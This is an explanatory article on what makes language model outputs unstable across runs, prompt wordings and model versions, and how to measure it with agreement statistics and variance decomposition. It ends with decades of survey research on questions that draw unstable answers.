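# How the design of instructions affects the stability of language model behavior

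## Why the same instruction can produce different behavior

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people direct it in ordinary language. An instruction is any text that tells the model what to do, from a single sentence to a policy of many pages. Companies that build a product on a model usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's developer page *Prompting* recommends putting tone and role in the system prompt and task details in the user's messages.

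The same system prompt and customer message can lead to a refund in one conversation and a refusal in another. An instruction to a language model does not determine the result the way a line of computer code does. Part of the cause is the system that runs the model. Another part is the wording of the instruction, which is the part its author controls.

A shop uses a model to answer its customers. The system prompt includes the sentence "Grant refunds requested within a reasonable time." A customer writes that she bought a kettle 45 days ago, has hardly used it and would like her money back. The owner has never decided whether 45 days is reasonable, but the model still has to respond.

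### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this for a customer-support assistant facing a refund request. Their toy version treats each possible action as a single token and gives the model four of them: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The probability of option *i* is

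pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z stands for the scores and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how far the decoder favors the front-runner. The scores stay the same in every row below.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

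At a temperature of 1, the assistant does something other than its most likely action in more than a third of runs (independent executions on the same fixed input). The assistant's random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator. An engineer who controls the model, the hardware and the generator's starting value can replay a run exactly, but the shop's owner rents the model over the internet and controls almost none of these.

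One early difference tends to grow, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. In plain conversation, the result may only be different wording. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when the assistant can act, a few different tokens can change the command it sends to the shop's software, and therefore the outcome for the customer. Models that reason at length before they answer also generate that reasoning token by token, which gives two runs many more chances to diverge.

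The instruction affects this process by changing the scores. Suppose that only two options remain, grant and deny, and that T is 1. If "grant" leads by 3 points, the assistant grants the refund in about 95% of runs. If it leads by 0.2, the figure is about 55%. For the 45-day kettle, a rule such as "within 30 days" should produce a wide gap between the scores, while "within a reasonable time" may produce a narrow one. But a model may have learned in training to consistently treat 45 days as too long, in which case the vague phrase will produce steady refusals. The arithmetic therefore gives a reason to expect vague instructions to make behavior less stable, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

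### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

The obvious remedy is to set the temperature to zero. Because the formula would then divide by zero, the software instead always picks the token with the highest score. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output.

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

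The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order varies mainly with the number of requests a server processes at once, not, as many engineers had assumed, because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable moments. The same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same answer every time. But to save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce different results at different times.

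These errors are tiny and usually change nothing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal probability, because a tiny change can then reverse their order and all the text that follows can diverge. Temperature zero therefore removes most of the randomness when one token is clearly the most probable, but leaves some when the top candidates are nearly tied.

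When the lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software frameworks that serve models have begun to adopt such routines, although the type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic can also alter a model's output. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes letting the server generate tokens first and verify them afterwards. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) examines whether further training can widen the margin between the top two tokens so that rounding cannot flip them. This continuing research suggests that most users cannot yet count on identical outputs.

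Differences in text may not amount to differences in behavior. Both versions of the Feynman text are true, since Queens is part of New York City, and a reader would hardly call them different behavior. Eighty distinct texts could all give the same answer in different words. The variation matters to the shop only if it changes whether the money is refunded.

As the temperature setting disappears from newer Claude and GPT models, the text of the instruction is one of the few controls their users have left. Anthropic writes in its guide to moving to Claude Opus 5 that its service has rejected any non-default temperature since Opus 4.7, and that a setting of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. It recommends using prompting to guide behavior instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers that they must remove the setting whenever the model's reasoning is switched on.

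### Three kinds of instability

The instability discussed so far is called run-to-run variance, in which behavior differs even though the model, instruction and input stay the same. For example, two customers who send the same message about the same kettle, each 45 days after ordering, get different answers. The term applies only if nothing else changes. A live assistant also consults an order database, a clock and perhaps a search tool, and Hydari and Iqbal list all of these as sources of variation unrelated to token sampling. If the second customer writes a day later, the order is 46 days old and the input has changed.

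Instability between wordings, or wording sensitivity, appears when someone rewrites an instruction without intending to change its meaning. Suppose a colleague tidies up the system prompt to read "If a customer asks for a refund within a reasonable time, grant it." No human employee would notice a difference, but the assistant could grant the kettle refund in every run under the old sentence and refuse it in every run under the new one. A tester who had tried only the old sentence, even a hundred times, would have reported perfect stability.

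The remaining kind of instability occurs between model versions, when the system prompt stays the same but the model changes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could now give unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally. The company's migration guide adds that the newer model does not extend an instruction from one item to another unprompted. If the shop's prompt mentions refunds only for kitchen goods, and the old version had been applying the rule to garden tools as well, the new version might stop. OpenAI describes a different shift in GPT-6 Astra, which is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions. An older assistant would choose a cutoff for "reasonable" without mentioning it, whereas Astra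 might ask the customer in the shop's chat window what the word means.

Improvements to a model can also make old instructions counterproductive. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting, so the self-check instructions that older models needed now lead to excessive checking, and Anthropic tells developers to delete them. Some changes in behavior don't depend on how the model reads instructions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default for "effort", the setting that governs how much the model thinks, fell from high to medium, and any program that had left it unset got the new value without a change to its code.

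These notices give no figures, so they show that versions differ but not by how much. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of upgrading to its own product. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes "chat-latest" as a label whose underlying model the company regularly updates. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends that developers tie their applications to one fixed snapshot of a model, because even snapshots within a family can give different results. This avoids the problem until the vendor retires the snapshot.

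### Steady between runs, unsteady between prompts

An experiment on gene selection suggests that getting stable results from repeated runs of the same prompt does not mean the results will be stable when the prompt is reworded. Repeating a run, though much less work, may therefore not replace writing and testing new wordings.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene measurements from lung tumors and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, a standard statistical program had already computed the difference in activity between the two tissues (the effect size) and the strength of the evidence for that difference (an adjusted p-value, where lower is stronger). In the relevant part of the study, the models had to choose the 20 most promising genes from 127 borderline ones, using only the table. Riasat set the temperature to zero and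 ran each prompt ten times.

Riasat compared pairs of lists using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either list. The overlap coefficient is the number on both lists divided by the length of the shorter one. Both measures range from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (complete agreement). The run-to-run figures below come from a prompt that sets the same task as the first of the two wordings. The last column is calculated from the overlap coefficient for lists of 20 genes.

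| Model | Between runs (Jaccard) | Between wordings (Jaccard) | Between wordings (overlap coefficient) | Genes in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

Gemini returned the same list ten times out of ten, and then, after a small rewrite, a list with 17 new names on it.

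Riasat describes the two prompts as variants in wording, but they do not mean quite the same thing. The first told the model to weigh effect size and statistical evidence together, while the second told it to rank primarily by effect size and use the p-value only to break ties. A careful human analyst might also produce two different lists, and Riasat concedes that the change of emphasis may have shifted the criteria. Gemini's 0.08 is therefore poor evidence that paraphrasing alone changes a model's behavior, and Claude's 1.00 is not clearly a good result, since Claude may have missed a change it should have acted on.

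The narrower conclusion, that consistency between runs does not guarantee consistency between wordings, still holds. All three models had perfect scores between runs, but their scores between wordings covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so nobody could have predicted the second set of scores from the first. The study covers one dataset and three models that their makers have since replaced, but a few counterexamples are enough to support this conclusion.

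Stable output can still be wrong. In another ranking task from the same experiment, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. They looked like real gene names and recurred across the repeated runs. A check against the table exposed the error, whereas further repetition would only have made the output look more trustworthy. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every refund after seven days is perfectly stable, but if the owner intended to allow a month, it consistently refuses refunds it should grant. Survey researchers distinguish stability from correctness, calling the first reliability and the second validity.

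Variation can also be useful. Someone who asks for ten opening lines for a story wants them to differ. For older models that still accept a temperature, Anthropic recommends values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and near 1 for creative ones. Hydari and Iqbal note that a decoder that always takes the most likely token can become repetitive, and *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic operation in principle. The shop's assistant can greet each customer differently, as long as two people with the same kettle and the same 45 days get the same decision.

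## How instability is measured and traced to its sources

A shop can count how often its assistant gives two customers with the same kettle the same decision. To do this, a tester sends the assistant one case many times and records the decision in each run, ignoring how it is worded. The tester can score these records in several ways, and an assistant with a perfect score on one measure can score zero on another.

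### Agreement between runs

Self-agreement is the share of pairs of runs on the same input in which a model makes the same decision. Suppose the assistant handles the kettle case ten times, granting the refund in seven runs and refusing it in three. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs grant the refund in 21 pairs and both refuse it in 3, so self-agreement is 24/45, or 53%. If the assistant grants the refund with probability p, self-agreement approaches p² + (1 − p)² as the number of runs grows. This limit is never below 50% when only two decisions are possible.

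This measure needs no answer key, so it suits rules that have no single correct reading. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) used 40 return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, such as what counts as "unused", and paired each with ten simulated customers. A conversation could end in seven ways, including a full refund, a replacement and a transfer to a human agent. Two people who checked ten of the requests disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Outcomes were more consistent within each of the four models tested than between models. An ambiguous policy can therefore produce consistent differences between models as well as erratic behavior within a single model.

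High self-agreement can also mean that the model pays no attention to the case. An assistant that grants 95% of refunds at random, whatever the customer writes, agrees with itself in 90.5% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement between runs on the same case. Dₑ is the rate we would expect if all the decisions were shuffled among the cases. For the random assistant both are 9.5%, so alpha is 0. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and social scientists commonly ask for at least 0.8.

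The correction can lower the score sharply when nearly all cases deserve the same answer. If an assistant grants the same 98% of cases every time and decides the other 2% by coin toss, its self-agreement is 99% but its alpha is only about 0.49. Alpha is low because the assistant decides at random the few cases that could show whether it can tell cases apart. It makes sense to report both figures.

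### Success in every run

Where a correct answer exists, a tester can ask for more than agreement. The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k independent runs on the same input succeed, averaged over inputs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for a test in which a model serves the customers of a shop or an airline, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. From n runs with c successes, they estimate it for each task as

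pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If granting the kettle refund is correct, the ten runs above give a pass^2 of 21/45, or 47%. Self-agreement was higher because it also counted the three pairs of matching refusals. An assistant that wrongly refuses every time has a self-agreement of 100% and a pass^k of zero.

An average success rate can hide this kind of instability. Two assistants can both succeed in 90% of runs but differ in pass^8, the probability of getting a randomly chosen case right eight times in a row. If the first has a 0.9 chance of success on every case, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The second has a pass^8 of 0.90 if it always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the other 10%. The second assistant's owner can find the cases it fails and send them to a person, but the first assistant's owner can't do this because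 it may fail on any case.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench in a single run, but its chance of solving a task in all eight runs (pass^8) was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest. The model must therefore have solved some tasks fairly consistently and others only occasionally. Some of the variation came from the input, because a second model played the customer and worded its messages differently in each run.

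*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests similar agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures steadiness by dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate. This only partly removes the effect of the average success rate. If every task has the same chance of success p, the ratio is p², which still rises with p.

### Splitting the variance

None of these figures identifies the source of the instability. To find it, testers vary the case, the wording and the run separately, then divide the total variance among them into parts called variance components. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) derives this split by applying the law of total variance twice.

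Let Y be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let μ be its overall mean. Sort the results into groups by some factor X, and let m be the mean of the group to which a result belongs. Then

Y − μ = (Y − m) + (m − μ)

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because within each group the deviations from the group's own mean average to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

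Var(Y) = Var(m) + average variance within groups

First, let each combination of case and wording be a group. Only the run varies within such a group, and if the chance of success there is p, the variance within it is p(1 − p). Next, apply the same law to the values of p, this time grouping them by case. Their variance splits into differences between cases and differences between wordings of the same case. The result has three terms:

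Var(Y) = Var(average p of each case) + average over cases of Var(p across wordings) + average of p(1 − p)

These are the case, wording and run components. A single case with two wordings, A and B, shows how the last two differ.

| Success with A | Success with B | Total variance | From wording | From runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

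The first two rows have the same overall success rate, 50%, and the same total variance, but the remedies differ. In the first row, the owner should use wording A. In the second, switching between A and B achieves nothing, and the owner needs a clearer rule or a different model. A tester who runs each wording only once cannot reliably tell the two situations apart, because half of all such tests in the second row will produce one success and one failure, which looks just like an effect of wording.

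The two assistants with a 90% success rate both have a total variance of 0.09. All of the variance comes from differences between runs for the assistant with an equal chance of success on every case, and from differences between cases for the one that always fails on the same tenth of them.

The wording component can be large even when two wordings have the same average score. Suppose A leads to correct decisions on kettles and wrong ones on toasters, while B does the reverse. If the shop sells equal numbers of each, both wordings score 50%, but every decision depends on which wording the owner chose. Comparing averages does not reveal this effect, which statisticians call an interaction between case and wording.

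### Why a more successful prompt can look steadier

The run variance p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the success rate is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to zero at 0% or 100%. In the earlier choice between granting and refusing, widening the correct option's lead from 0.2 points to 3 cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05, although the decoder samples in the same way.

The improvement is real for the customers, but it complicates identifying which features of an instruction steady a model's behavior. Any change that makes a task easier will raise the success rate and so reduce the run variance, even if it has no separate effect on stability. A fair comparison needs prompts with similar success rates, or an analysis on the log-odds scale, which has no floor or ceiling. Statistical tests that compare two drafts must account for the same problem.

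It also affects comparisons between models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It measures outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. This equals 1 minus the run variance as a fraction of its maximum. The score is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90%, and 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails. Consistency stayed low across all the models, even those run at temperature zero, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Repeated failure might also explain part of the result, since a weak model that fails a task all five times scores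 1 for consistency.

### Choosing how many wordings and runs to test

Psychologists met a similar problem in exams, where a mark depends on the candidate but also on the question and the examiner. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and his colleagues published a general method for separating such influences, called generalizability theory. Its users first run a pilot in which they cross the conditions with one another, for example by trying every case with every wording several times, and estimate the variance components. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how precise a larger test would be. For N cases, V wordings and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

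σ²(case)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(case × wording)/(N·V) + σ²(run)/(N·V·R)

where the second term covers shifts that a wording causes in all cases alike and the third covers the interaction. More runs reduce only the last term. More cases reduce every term except the one for wording, so a test with thousands of cases and a single wording can give a very precise answer that holds only for that wording.

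Messing (2026) shows this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. He had language models judge the same pairs of answers. A 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording should contain the average over all his judges and wordings 95% of the time. Its coverage was reasonable with 100 matches per model but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result of one setup.

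As an example of a decision study, suppose half of the wordings the shop owner might plausibly write succeed on the kettle case every time, and the other half succeed 60% of the time. The wording variance is then 0.04 and the run variance is 0.12. The owner can do 20 runs and wants to estimate the average success rate across all these wordings.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
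| 1 | 20 | 21 percentage points |
| 4 | 5 | 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 1 | 9 percentage points |

Even an unlimited number of runs with one wording would leave an error of 20 points. Twenty wordings give the most accurate average, but someone has to write them and check that they mean the same thing. With only one run of each, the owner also cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. Four wordings with five runs each would be a sensible compromise.

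The right test design also depends on what the owner wants to know. If a sentence will go into the system prompt and never be changed, its wording is a fixed condition. The test then needs more runs and cases, and other wordings matter only as possible replacements. If colleagues will keep editing the prompt, the owner needs to know how results vary across wordings. The same data can show good stability for one wording but poor stability across wordings.

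*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a worked example of how much measured reliability depends on which sources of variation are counted. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models. Three models grade 120 short texts by language learners, using four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs of each combination. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is about 0.93 between runs of one model with one wording. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the grades that reflects real differences between the texts. For a single grade, it is only 0.74 when other wordings and models are treated as equally acceptable. Using five runs of the same setup raises it to 0.78, while using two wordings with two models, at one run each, raises it to 0.88 with four calls instead of five.

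### How much comes from each source

Across four analyses, the share of variation attributed to wording ranges from under 3% to about half. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they counted as a change of wording.

Brittlebench reports the largest share of variance due to prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues made fifteen kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice tests, including typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the openly available models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The changes almost never removed information needed for the answer. A model that checked 2,400 samples of the kinds of change most likely to do so found 5 failures.

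Those shares are upper bounds on the effect of the changes because the team ran each version only once, so the wording component includes any variance between runs. Most of the changes also damage the instruction in ways an author would not on purpose. In the typo condition, for example, each word had a 50% chance of being targeted. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and the most harmful paraphrase by 0.4. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

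The share of variance caused by changes to the text also depends on the choice of test cases. That share was more than half on MMLU, a broad exam in many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other four tests, differences between questions were the main source of variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in their robustness to the form of the text. A high share may therefore mean that the questions differ little in difficulty for the models, not that the models are especially fragile.

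Messing also analyzed MMLU and found that all the terms involving wording together made up 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. These percentages exaggerate the contrast with Brittlebench, which divides up the variance of single answers, while Messing divides up the uncertainty of an average over 200 questions, four wordings and eight runs at each setting. The averaging has already removed most of the variation between wordings and runs. His wordings also had to keep the task and the answer format constant, which excludes most of the changes tested in Brittlebench.

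Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses from each model to each of ten prompts. A scoring program rated originality, and the researchers counted the ideas. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, which none of the prompts was designed to influence. Variation between repeated runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively.

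The 36% reflects changes in strategy, which are meant to alter the output, more than sensitivity to wording. Five of the ten prompts changed the strategy, for example by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or by warning it against generic ideas. The four minor variations, which included a rephrasing and a version with spelling errors, scored about the same as the original. The run share for originality is probably low in part because each score is an average over all the ideas in a response, typically dozens.

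Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the run component for programming. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each, and used the site's own software to judge the 15,840 results. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. For the median model, differences between runs accounted for about a quarter of the variance of a single result. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around that model's score by only 14%, and by at most 23% for any model in the main analysis. Most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the test.

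That limit applies to predictions of performance on new problems. For a fixed list of cases, such as 50 typical refund requests that a shop must get right, the case term drops out and the error keeps shrinking with more runs. Zhou and colleagues add that two or three runs are usually enough to estimate the components, which is impossible with a single run. Their result comes from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and they expect a larger run component at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

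| Study | What varies | Cases | Wording or prompt | Runs | Choice of model and remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, most open models | Single exam answers | About 50% | About 50%, including runs | Not separated | – |
| Messing, MMLU | Average exam score | 80% | 3% | Under 1% | 17% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Score per response | One task only | 36% | 11% | 53% |
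| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Count per response | One task only | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Zhou and colleagues, median model | Single programs | About 75% | Not in the split | About 25% | – |

These studies varied the text of exam questions, coding prompts and a creativity exercise, not the kind of instruction found in a shop's refund policy. Their method can be applied to system prompts, but their percentages should not be.

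### How much of it is crude scoring

Some reported sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring method rather than the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the earlier evidence. Many studies scored open-ended answers by matching them against a fixed pattern. For multiple-choice questions, they often scored the option the model assigned the highest probability rather than the answer it would have written. With a new prompt template, either method can mark the model wrong even when it would still write the right answer.

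The team tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 templates for each, and scored the answers both in the traditional way and with a second language model as judge. The most striking difference was for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on a set of school science questions. Under traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. People who checked samples of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. On mathematics problems, a careful rule-based program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results as steady as the judge's, which suggests that the instability came from crude scoring rules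 rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

Messing found a clear instance of the same effect. A fifth version of his MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran until they hit the length limit. He excluded that version from the analysis. If he had kept it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, the wording share would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. Brittlebench may contain some of this effect too, because its software reads the answer only from between two fixed tags.

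The most important limit to this objection comes from Hua and colleagues' own data. Their standard deviations describe average accuracy, in which gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When people judged the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. Averages conceal this interaction between case and wording, which matters to a customer whose refund depends on a single answer. The experiment used one run per template and always took the most likely token, so it cannot show how many of these differences would also have appeared between runs of the same template. The models were also mostly small ones from 2024 and early 2025.

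Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate. A person can understand either "B" or "the second option", but a program that expects a single letter may stop working if it receives the longer answer. If the shop's software cannot read the assistant's decision to grant a refund, the customer does not get one, even if the reply was sensible.

Tests that check what a model did, rather than how it phrased its answer, can avoid the dispute. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task, including 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which are graded mainly on the final state of a database. Some models still did noticeably worse with the paraphrases, although the newest generally showed modest improvements. Crude text matching can explain little of that loss. With only 26 tasks, however, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the differences between models.

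## What survey research found about questions that get unstable answers

Survey researchers found this problem in people long before language models existed. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, asked the same 831 people in January and June 1980 how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) groups their answers as cooperate, middle, tougher or unsure. Only half of the people fell into the same group both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. About 13% switched between cooperate and tougher. Krippendorff's alpha for these answers works out to about 0.3, far below the usual standard of 0.8.

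### Missing opinions or vague questions

The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate with *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), in which he argued that many people have no real opinion on many public issues but pick an answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer. He drew on a panel survey, which questioned the same people repeatedly from 1956 to 1960. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have been less correlated over four years than over two, but the correlations were typically just as high. The overall split of opinion also hardly moved, so genuine changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly.

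Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, also treated most of the changes as random error but attributed the error to the questions. In his model, people have steady opinions but report them with error because the questions and answer categories are vague. When he applied the model to Converse's data, this vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency. He found only slight differences across the population in how people understood the questions, which fits poorly with a theory that attributes the inconsistency to a particular group of people without opinions. He also noted that Converse had revised his questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

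Zaller and Feldman thought neither explanation identified what makes answers unstable. Converse and his followers later described attitudes as more or less "crystallized", but nobody had measured crystallization except through the stability it was supposed to explain. Achen's side attributed half or more of the variance in typical answers to "measurement error" without saying what produced the error.

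Their alternative is that most people hold a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons to favor one side or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, and people answer from whichever come most easily. Someone thinking of waste at the Pentagon may favor cutting the defense budget, but oppose the cut when a foreign threat is in the news. Neither answer is a guess or a misreported opinion.

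This account also explains why earlier questions can change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among those first asked about admitting American reporters to Russia. The earlier question probably made respondents think of fairness.

*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) provides more direct evidence. Interviewers asked people what came to mind about three policy issues, including whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. About 40% gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over two interviews a month apart. Mixed feelings are therefore common, but this does not prove that they cause people's answers to change. Answers to these three questions were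 unusually steady, perhaps because the interval was short and people had talked the issues through.

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, a question that supplies the main arguments should get more stable answers. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) compared questions that framed the issue with versions that did not, and found only modest support for this prediction.

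### Three sources of random error

These explanations can all be true at once. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, list three sources of random error:

- **No attitude.** The person has never formed a view and picks an answer.
- **Ambiguous internal cues.** The person has feelings about the issue, but they conflict or are hard to bring to mind. Or a whole range of positions would be acceptable, and the question demands a single point.
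- **Ambiguous answer options.** The person has a clear view but cannot tell which answer expresses it.

Answer options can fail because none of them fits the respondent's view or because their wording is unclear. For example, someone who would allow abortion only to save the mother's life has no accurate answer to a question that asks only whether they favor or oppose legal abortion. A smoker asked how often they smoke may hesitate between "frequently" and "sometimes" but can probably count the cigarettes they smoked in the last 48 hours.

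To test which features of a question matter, Alwin and Krosnick needed to measure reliability, the share of the variance in answers that is not random error. If y is a person's answer, τ the true position and ε the random error, then y = τ + ε and

reliability = Var(τ) / Var(y)

Two interviews are not enough to estimate this, because a different answer may reflect a real change of mind. Three interviews are enough if reliability stays constant and each true position depends only on the one before it. Write ρ for reliability, r₁₂ for the correlation between answers in interviews 1 and 2, and s₁₂ for the correlation between the true positions behind them. Then

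r₁₂ = ρ · s₁₂  r₂₃ = ρ · s₂₃  r₁₃ = ρ · s₁₂ · s₂₃

and therefore

ρ = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose all three correlations between answers are 0.4. Reliability is then 0.4, and the true positions have not moved. This is roughly the pattern Converse saw. If r₁₃ is instead 0.2 and the other two correlations stay at 0.4, reliability is 0.8 and people have changed their minds. The formula separates random error from real change, but it cannot show whether the error came from the person or the question, which is why Converse and Achen could interpret the same data so differently.

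### What 96 questions showed

Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American panel surveys conducted between 1956 and 1980, each with three rounds of interviews. The average reliability was 0.58, so random error made up about 42% of the variance in answers to a typical question. The averages below allow for differences in the time between interviews.

| Topic | Questions | Average reliability |
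|---|---|---|
| Political candidates | 16 | 0.72 |
| Party identification | 9 | 0.71 |
| Liberal or conservative ideology | 5 | 0.64 |
| Policy issues | 33 | 0.54 |
| Social groups | 17 | 0.52 |
| Political influence and alienation | 16 | 0.48 |

Labeling every point on the answer scale seemed to make answers much more reliable. Among 13 seven-point scales, the 5 with a verbal label on every point had an average reliability of 0.783, compared with 0.570 for the 8 with labels only at the two ends. Adjusting for differences in survey design did not change these averages.

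More answer options improved reliability in some cases. On rating scales, reliability generally rose as the number of points increased from three to seven, but nine points were no better than seven. Three-point scales were less reliable than two-point scales, contrary to the prediction that a middle option would help people without strong views. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that two options work well because people have to say only which side they are on, not how strongly. On agree-disagree questions, five options were no more reliable than two.

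Offering a "don't know" option did not make answers more reliable. After adjustment, the ten seven-point scales with the option had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the three without it. Perhaps people without an opinion reliably choose the midpoint when they can't answer "don't know", so letting them opt out lowers the average. The difference could also be due to chance, since only three scales lacked the option.

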